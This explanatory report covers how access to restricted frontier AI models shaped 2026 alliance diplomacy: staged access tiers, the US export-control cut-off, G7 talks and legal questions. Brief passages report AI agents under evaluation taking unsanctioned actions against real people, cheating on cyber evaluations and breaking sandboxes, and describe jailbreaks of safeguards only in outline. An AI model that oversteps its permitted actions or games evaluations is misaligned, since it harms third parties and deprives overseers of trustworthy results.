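# Access to restricted AI systems as an instrument of alliance diplomacy

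## What is a restricted AI system, and what forms can access to it take?

A restricted AI system is an AI model, or a version of one, that is available only to approved users. The restrictions mostly apply to frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. The main examples come from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which now release their strongest systems in stages so that government testers and a limited number of vetted organisations can use capabilities withheld from the public version.

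Staged access began as a safety measure, because a model that helps defenders find security holes in software can also help attackers find them. It also gave the US government something to bargain with, since allied governments want these models and the companies that make them are subject to US law. In June 2026, the US government cut off all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from two Anthropic models for just under three weeks. Access leverage is the influence a supplier has over an ally because it can grant, limit or withdraw access to something the ally needs. A supplier's leverage depends first on what an ally actually possesses when it "has access" to a model.

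### Weights and hosted access

A trained model is a large file of learned numbers called weights. To run it, a computer uses those numbers in a long series of calculations that turn the user's text into an answer. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. In the opinion piece *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) contrasts models, which can cross a border in seconds, with advanced chips, which are heavy and come from a few manufacturers. This argument applies only once someone outside the developer has the weights, so Cody goes too far in concluding that controlling AI models is unworkable.

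Once someone else has a copy of the weights, though, the developer cannot cut off their access. Some developers accept this and publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported on open-weight protein models whose makers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but anyone with the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and this might undo the filtering's effect.

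With hosted access, the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests over the network and receive only the answers. Because every request passes through machines the supplier controls, the supplier can close one account, refuse one type of question, or turn the model off for everybody. It can act quickly, but it can restrict a particular group of users only if it can identify them. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended both models for all users, although the government's order covered only foreign nationals, because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

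Hosting also lets the supplier see the user's work. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, its most capable, for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. It says it uses the data only for safety and logs every time a person accesses it. A foreign security agency that uses such a model to examine its own code still leaves a record of that code on someone else's servers.

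### Who gets what

The developer's home government usually sees a model first. On June 30, 2026, Anthropic promised designated US agencies early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards. Before general release, the agencies can measure what the model does and try to defeat the safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff and computing power. The promise is voluntary, so Anthropic formally decides whether to grant access, and the agencies have no right to block a release. Anthropic was probably under some pressure, however, since it published the promise on the day the government lifted its export controls. Some agencies also use models for their own purposes. The National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, has used Mythos in this way since the spring.

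An ally can also get early access through its AI security institute. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) so that they could evaluate its capabilities and safeguards. Here too, the laboratory decides whether to grant access. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, although the British and American institutes also agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Evaluators receive stronger models than most customers can buy because, as Anthropic notes, cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards that ship with released models. An institute can use this access to measure what a model can do and warn its government, but not to defend the country's networks. Testing also carries risks, and during a routine cyber evaluation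 in 2026, AI agents under test at AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Most of the argument over access concerns vetted users. Anthropic began giving them access in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, which provided Claude Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model, to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to about forty others that run critical infrastructure. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is weaker than Mythos Preview at finding software flaws, to thousands of vetted defenders. A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of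 the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Since October Anthropic has run a single scheme with three tiers, described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Each higher tier removes blocks and adds identity checks and security requirements, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum. The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as monitoring networks and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access covers authorised mock attacks and is open only to organisations. The Glasswing members move into the third tier, called Specialized Access in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

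Two organisations that both count as "vetted" can hold very different tools, depending on their tier of access. OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has a Blue and a Red level. In testing reported in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work. The Blue version, with the system-level cyber guardrails off, answered 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red version, answered 95%. Removing the system-level guardrails barely changed the result, so most of the refusals presumably come from the model's own training.

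Customers can also use a restricted model inside a finished product without joining a verification programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August 2026 that the company's code-scanning service, Claude Security, would run on Mythos 5. Axios reported that OpenAI lets firms such as IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike build its cyber models into their own products and services. The user gets the findings and fixes but cannot use the model freely.

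People without special access use the public version of a system, within limits set by the laboratory's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version does defensive work, such as reviewing code for security, but blocks the creation of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Before the launch, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cyber capabilities.

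### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released together on June 9, 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable runs with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests and outputs in sensitive areas. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involve no such fallback, and in those sessions Fable performs effectively the same as Mythos. Mythos 5 for security teams is this model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for biologists with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

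Anthropic kept this arrangement for the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on November 9, 2026, again as one model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

The boundary between the public and restricted versions is only as good as the classifiers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of behaviour, would give ordinary Fable users much of what Mythos users have. Participants in Anthropic's external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but Anthropic also disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. The June order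 followed a narrower finding by Amazon researchers, which Anthropic says exposed no capability that weaker models lack.

When the US government began to relax the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders, while Fable 5, the more heavily guarded version, stayed restricted (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). Mythos was cleared first because control over it relied on a short list of known US organisations, whereas control over Fable relied on classifiers that the government had just come to doubt.

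### Why governments want these models

The best public evidence comes from cyber defence, and much of it from AISI, which built a simulated corporate network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network modelled on industrial control systems.

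A few weeks later the institute had a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed the attack on the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the attack on the industrial network, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Cody puts the GPT-5.5 figure at one in ten, but the institute's own figure is the better guide. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six and three could easily be luck, so the corporate result alone does not establish that Mythos was ahead. The industrial result is better evidence of a lead.

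These results may not carry over to real networks, because the simulations had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems after someone had already gained entry. It also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is a reason to treat any single success rate with caution. However, AISI capped the computing budget for each run and expects that a larger budget would have produced better scores.

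Some specialists thought the April launch was oversold. The security expert Bruce Schneier called it a PR play, but agreed with those who were alarmed by the implications. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws that Anthropic presented as a discovery. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks.

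Those doubts concern models that are now several generations old. Pogorelec reports that in Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Reports from outside users are better evidence of how well Mythos finds new vulnerabilities. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. An unnamed security firm found that one in six confirmed bugs from Mythos had escaped every other frontier model it tried. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on one exploit benchmark, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym.

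Governments want access because these systems can help them find and fix software vulnerabilities faster. Some of the organisations in Anthropic's early programme reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. In the same programme, one analyst at the contractor Booz Allen reviewed eight live systems in twelve days, a job that the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) reports both figures. Both companies have services to sell, but the institute's tests point in the same direction. An ally benefits even without access, since repairs to a common browser or operating system reach everyone who uses it. But nobody with a Mythos account is likely to check the ally's own tax or health-record software unless the ally has an account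 itself or can ask someone who does.

### Who can say yes or no

The laboratory makes the first decisions about access, but its home government also has a say. The laboratory chooses the tiers, runs the vetting and can drop a customer, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) called the result a new power centre in the industry. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen Mythos access from about 50 organisations to 120, citing possible misuse and a shortage of computing power that might slow the government's own use. By June the government was issuing orders. After it relented, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other domestic and international partners could return.

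When a customer reaches the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, that cloud host has to enable the model in its own service and can attach conditions on location and staff. Since November 30, verified US public-sector teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a separate region that Amazon built for work under US arms-export rules and that US citizens operate. An allied ministry that buys through one of these hosts depends on two American companies, the developer and the host, and on the US government, which has authority over both.

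The ally's own regulators can also restrict access, but they cannot order a model into the country if the laboratory or Washington withholds it. A data protection authority or banking supervisor can forbid domestic organisations to use a foreign model, or set terms for its use. In spring 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month. Such an authority might also examine terms like Anthropic's 30-day retention rule.

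## What happened when allies were given, refused and restored access in 2026?

When Anthropic opened Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, it named eleven partners, all American, and let in about forty other organisations that it did not name. It set aside up to $100 million in credits for members to use Claude Mythos Preview. Allied governments had no obvious way to join. Anthropic argued that the US and its allies needed to keep a decisive lead in AI, but it offered to work with "local, state, and federal representatives", which in practice means American ones.

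The UK got early access through its AI Security Institute, which Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes as one of the first bodies outside the US to test the model. By the start of June, some British financial institutions also had access, according to The Next Web. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that no European bank had it. Reuters may have meant banks in the EU, or the British institutions may not have been banks.

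The European Commission had more difficulty getting access. It held four or five meetings with Anthropic, starting soon after the April announcement, but the talks stalled. In late May Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press their case, and Anthropic then offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. An unnamed source told Agence Europe, for its article *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on a framework for secure access on the European side. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed the agency could not yet use the model. OpenAI moved faster, and the Commission had been able to use GPT-5.5-Cyber since May, according to Ground News' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*, an aggregator's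 summary.

### The June expansion

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The White House had opposed a smaller expansion in April. The new organisations included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, as well as vendors whose code governments rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model, so the total includes some organisations that did not yet have access.

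Anthropic said that the expansion followed several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others. Unnamed officials gave the Washington Post a less friendly account, which two other outlets relayed with slightly different orders of events. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* reports that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations for government approval, then added 50 more without promptly telling the authorities. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic showed officials the 111 organisations it planned to add, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. In both versions, officials found out late about some of the members, apparently including a South Korean telecom company.

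WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* (2026) identified the company as SK Telecom, which had invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. Samsung Electronics and the Korea Internet and Security Agency, a government body, were also members of Glasswing. Shortly after the June 2 announcement, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic immediately did so. WIRED's sources said the government did not threaten export controls at that point.

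The case for treating SK Telecom itself as a Chinese risk looks weak. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. Officials were more worried about its parent, SK Group, whose affiliates have large Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. SK Telecom denied any connection to China. The US government got an allied company's access to a restricted model revoked by privately asking the developer, and the public learned of this only after the much larger cut-off that followed.

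### The launch and the shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic as saying that the company had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that officials had not objected. On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

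Most public information about that Friday comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Axios. An administration official said the government talked with Anthropic for hours early in the day and failed to persuade it to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time telling it to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The time of the formal order is better established, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it arrived at 5:21 p.m. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

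The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), Anthropic would have to apply for individually validated licences to export, re-export or transfer Mythos 5 or Fable 5 within the US, and violations would bring financial and civil penalties. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

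The restriction covered every location outside the US and every foreign person inside it. US export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"), so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries, according to Axios, so the people who newly lost the right to use the models were mostly in allied and neutral countries, or were foreigners living in the US. Americans also lost access because Anthropic had shut both models down for everyone.

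Anthropic's other models stayed available, and at least some members of Glasswing kept access to Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, summarises a Bloomberg report that several early testers still had access a week after the order. Two American companies, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco, confirmed that they did. Bloomberg also reported that other participants, including ENISA, had lost access.

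That last claim seems to conflict with the rest of the evidence. An ENISA official had said in early June that the agency did not have active access, so it probably lost only an offer of access. The order also does not explain why any member would lose the Preview, because it named only the two newer models. Some members may already have moved to Mythos 5, or Anthropic may have been cautious about its foreign partners. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reported that Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg and that JPMorgan Chase had cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models.

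### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, made the administration's on-the-record case in a post on X the day after the order. He wrote that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the administration had asked Amodei to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model" (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*). When Amodei refused, Sacks said, the government reluctantly issued the order. Reece (2026), a blogger, quotes Sacks as calling the demand a "reasonable safety request" and finding Anthropic's reaction at odds with its reputation for safety. Sacks also denied that the order was linked to the company's earlier disputes with the Pentagon, which included a lawsuit over the use of its models in autonomous weapons.

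Sacks gave this account under his own name, but he introduced it as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, not as first-hand. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces his post.

Anthropic said in its statement that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said it had reviewed the report it believed had prompted the order and found that other public models could do the same things. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts", but said this order did not follow such a process. It warned that applying the order's standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier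 models.

The two accounts differ mainly over whether the finding justified asking Anthropic to fix or withdraw Fable. Anthropic did not deny in its statement that officials had asked for this before the letter arrived, and sources on both sides told Axios about such conversations. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report because Anthropic shared it with her, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the model the kind of question that ordinary defenders ask. In Sacks's favour, a fix was possible. Within three weeks Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests. This doesn't show whether Anthropic could have done anything useful in 90 minutes.

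Unnamed sources offered other motives, which matter more for allies. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Semafor reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, which could let China copy the model. Semafor could not establish which group this was or how it got in. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in the conversations about Fable. Officials told The Washington Post that the government had lost trust in Anthropic's management of the access list and had been weighing controls for weeks before the launch. Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post, and that a tip from Amazon set off the order.

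An administration official gave Axios another reason, saying the models had to stay locked down until the US government's own national security systems were "hardened", which could take a few weeks. For the same reason, the official said, any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. If the order was meant to address a faulty safeguard, allies could expect to regain access once Anthropic repaired it, but if it was meant to give the US time to protect itself first, they would have to wait however good the safeguards were. The available evidence does not show which motive weighed more, but the administration's answer to the allies a few days later fits the second better.

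### The Evian summit

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France from June 15 to 17, three days after the order. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, sought an exemption to restore British citizens' and companies' access to both models. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", given the purpose of the controls. "It's America making sure the technology is protected," the official said, as quoted in Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic's most advanced* (2026). Nobody in the administration seems to have repeated this on the record.

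On the same day Reuters, following the Financial Times, reported that the G7 was discussing a way around the ban. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources on the proposal, which would exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban and let them use American frontier models. One source said delegates had raised it on the sidelines of the opening dinner, mainly with Lutnick, who had sent the order. Another said the partners could be countries or companies.

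Approving a country would give its government some say over who used the models there, while approving individual companies would leave the selection to the United States. This distinction may explain how the administration could rule out exemptions while Lutnick listened to proposals. An official who thought it illogical to exempt the whole of the UK could still accept a named British bank or security agency.

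President Emmanuel Macron of France said on June 17 that he expected progress on broadening access in the coming weeks. He argued that wider access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI if they feared that it could be shut off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that both sides would gain if the EU used the best models. Stargardter (2026) reported both leaders' remarks in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Macron had also already discussed options with Amodei and planned separate meetings with executives from OpenAI and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026).

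The summit ended without an agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders pledged closer coordination on frontier AI and assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess its effects on financial stability, productivity and labour markets. One of the diplomats had told Reuters beforehand not to expect a statement on trusted partners.

None of these reports describes a demand on an ally in exchange for access. The demands that officials made during the cut-off were on Anthropic, first to drop SK Telecom and then to fix or withdraw Fable. Allies asked for access, and officials refused, citing the protection of American technology. The administration was willing to pressure allies by other means that week. A Human Events headline on June 15 reported Trump's threat of a 100% tariff on French wine unless Macron ended France's digital services tax. Someone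 may have privately demanded something in return for model access, but this did not come out in what the three diplomats told Reuters, and they had some reason to mention it because their countries had just lost access.

### A list of American organisations

The first relief came on June 26, when Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 in a second letter for the organisations listed in an annex. Parts of the letter appear in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The annex listed more than 100 companies and institutions, many of them Fortune 500 firms, and Anthropic described those that regained access as US organisations. Everyone else remained under the controls. According to DW, the administration did not disclose how it had vetted the organisations or why it chose them.

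The exemption also covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff. A French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5, while the French government's cybersecurity staff could not. On June 12 access had depended on nationality, but two weeks later it depended on working for an organisation that Washington had approved, which a company can check far more easily.

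OpenAI faced something similar without a published order. On the same day, it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic made commitments on testing and information sharing. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1, after the public in allied countries had gone without it for just under three weeks. Allies did not regain Mythos 5 at the same time. The licence requirement had ended, but Anthropic was still consulting Washington about which foreign members of Glasswing to let back in.

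### Allied access since July

ENISA's case is the best documented. On September 10 Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, confirmed that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026) noted that selected partners had received the model three months earlier. Techzine reports that ENISA may use it only for defence. The agency did not get Mythos 5.1, then the newest version. The UK's institute did not have that version either, according to an unnamed insider.

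The June order accounts for only a small part of the delay. ENISA waited about a hundred days between Anthropic's offer and the confirmation in September, and the export controls were in force for 18 of them. The two sides had not agreed on terms before the order, and Techzine, citing Bloomberg, describes months of wrangling over the nature and scope of access. The continuing consultation with Washington may also have added to the delay, but neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said so.

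OpenAI gave ENISA its restricted models with less trouble than Anthropic did, partly because the government never publicly ordered it to cut off foreigners. ENISA had GPT-5.6-Cyber before it got Mythos 5, and then got GPT-6 Astra, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) also reports Regnier's confirmation that ENISA has Astra. It is unclear whether ENISA received Astra with the cyber safeguards on or off.

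Much less is publicly known about how Google has treated allies. An administration official told Axios in June that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none had reached the level set by Mythos. The June controls therefore did not cover Google's models. Google appears in published accounts mostly as a Glasswing partner and a cloud host for Anthropic's models.

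The table lists the allied organisations whose access, or loss of it, has become public.

| Organisation | Access to Mythos models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tested Mythos Preview in spring; did not have Mythos 5.1 in September | The institute's own published tests; for 5.1, an unnamed insider in Techzine |
| ENISA (EU) | Mythos 5 from September, for defensive use; did not have 5.1 at that point | Commission spokesperson, on the record; the defensive limit is from Techzine |
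| NATO | Member of Glasswing | Techzine, without a named source |
| Korea Internet and Security Agency, Samsung Electronics | Members of Glasswing by June; later status not public | WIRED |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | Lost access in early June at the White House's request | Unnamed sources in WIRED |
| British financial institutions | Had access by early June | The Next Web; Reuters reported no European banks |

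The list is incomplete because Anthropic has not named the organisations it admitted in June, which are in more than 15 countries. Its rules have also changed since September. Under the three-tier scheme it announced on October 6, existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, and every tier includes Mythos 5.1 and future models. A foreign member in good standing should therefore now have a newer model than ENISA had in September, but Anthropic did not say how many of its international partners had regained access by then.

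There is no public sign that the G7 adopted the trusted partners scheme. Once the controls ended on June 30, allies no longer needed an exemption, so the proposal became much less urgent. Allied organisations have since gained access one at a time, through talks with Anthropic or OpenAI. The Commission is working with ENISA on a European blueprint for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that should be ready by the end of 2026.

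## What legal powers let a government decide which foreigners may use a model?

In June 2026, the US government shut foreign users out of two models using export controls, which require permission before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign persons. Officials had previously applied these rules to AI mainly by restricting the chips that models run on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the June order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order lasted 18 days, apparently without a court ruling on its legality. The government still claims the power and has built several looser arrangements around it.

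### From the statute to a private letter

The Export Control Reform Act became law on August 13, 2018. It is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations (Akin Gump, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these regulations, which mostly cover products and technology with both civilian and military uses.

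The rules apply only when someone exports an "item", which means a commodity, software or technology. Technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item". The two main kinds of export under the Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), are sending an item out of the country in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a deemed export). Foreign persons include foreign companies and governments, and individuals who are not US citizens, lawful permanent residents or protected persons such as refugees. Under the June order, a French engineer in California could have kept using Fable 5 with a green card but not with a work visa.

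Finally, a rule has to require a licence. BIS usually imposes this requirement by adding an item to a public list. No entry on the list covered model weights in June 2026, because the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era measure that would have added one.

BIS can also bypass the list by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, telling it that certain transactions now need a licence. The letter is private and takes effect without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), BIS sent such letters about exports to China to the chip company Nvidia as recently as 2025.

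Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the same device on June 12. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), he relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of Title 50 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report.

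The order could also have created duties for Anthropic's customers. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies with Fable built into their own tools might have to keep foreign staff from accessing it, even when the tools sent requests to the model automatically.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Most of the lawyers who wrote about the order had doubts on this point, because someone with hosted access never receives the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control. One is the weights, which fit the law most easily because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the supplier's servers, so a control on them alone would affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users.

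Commerce might instead be controlling the model's answers, if they contain information needed to build or use something already controlled, such as software for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. The broadest reading is that any use of the running model is an export. The June order needed this reading, since Lutnick named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

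Past positions of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) count against using export controls to restrict remote access to a model. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if the user received no technology or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions are still on the agency's website. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that the mere possibility of access to technology does not count as a release of it.

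The Commerce Department could reply that distillation lets rivals copy a model without receiving its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing models with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the US is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because the government could argue that copying a model is a more practical threat than reconstructing source code. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from its models through distillation.

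In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. A bill passed by one chamber is weak evidence of what a 2018 statute means, but the three BIS opinions support the same reading. Based on the published law, the government has the weaker case for controlling hosted access.

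### Can one letter cover every nationality?

Section 744.22 mainly targets a short list of adversaries. Its general prohibition covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, among other destinations and users, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025). The agency created the rule in January 2021, after Congress had authorised controls on Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services. Lutnick used it to cut off users in Britain, Japan and every other allied country. CEPA, a transatlantic think tank, reports that both British and American officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

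The best defence of the worldwide scope is the risk of diversion, in which an item reaches someone other than its intended user. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account from London, and Anthropic had no reliable way to tell that person from a British customer. Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" in his second letter, on June 26, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the risk some factual basis, but says it is unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

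The risk of diversion is a better reason to ban anonymous consumer accounts than to ban ENISA or Anthropic's own foreign researchers, whose identities the company knew. In section 4817, Congress also told the Commerce Secretary to consider likely users and countries already under restrictions when deciding how strict a control should be. A rule that treats allies and adversaries alike is hard to reconcile with that instruction, though the Secretary only has to weigh these factors and could still choose a worldwide control.

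Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, HSF Kramer reports. If it collects this data reliably, a future order could exclude foreigners without cutting off Americans. This would remove one of the problems that made the June order hard to sustain.

### What notice, reasons and appeal are owed?

U.S. export-control decisions carry few procedural protections. Congress exempted most of them from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that require public consultation on new rules and allow courts to review agency decisions (50 U.S.C. § 4821). Anyone who sues therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their powers under the statute or broke the Constitution, which is harder than showing that they decided carelessly.

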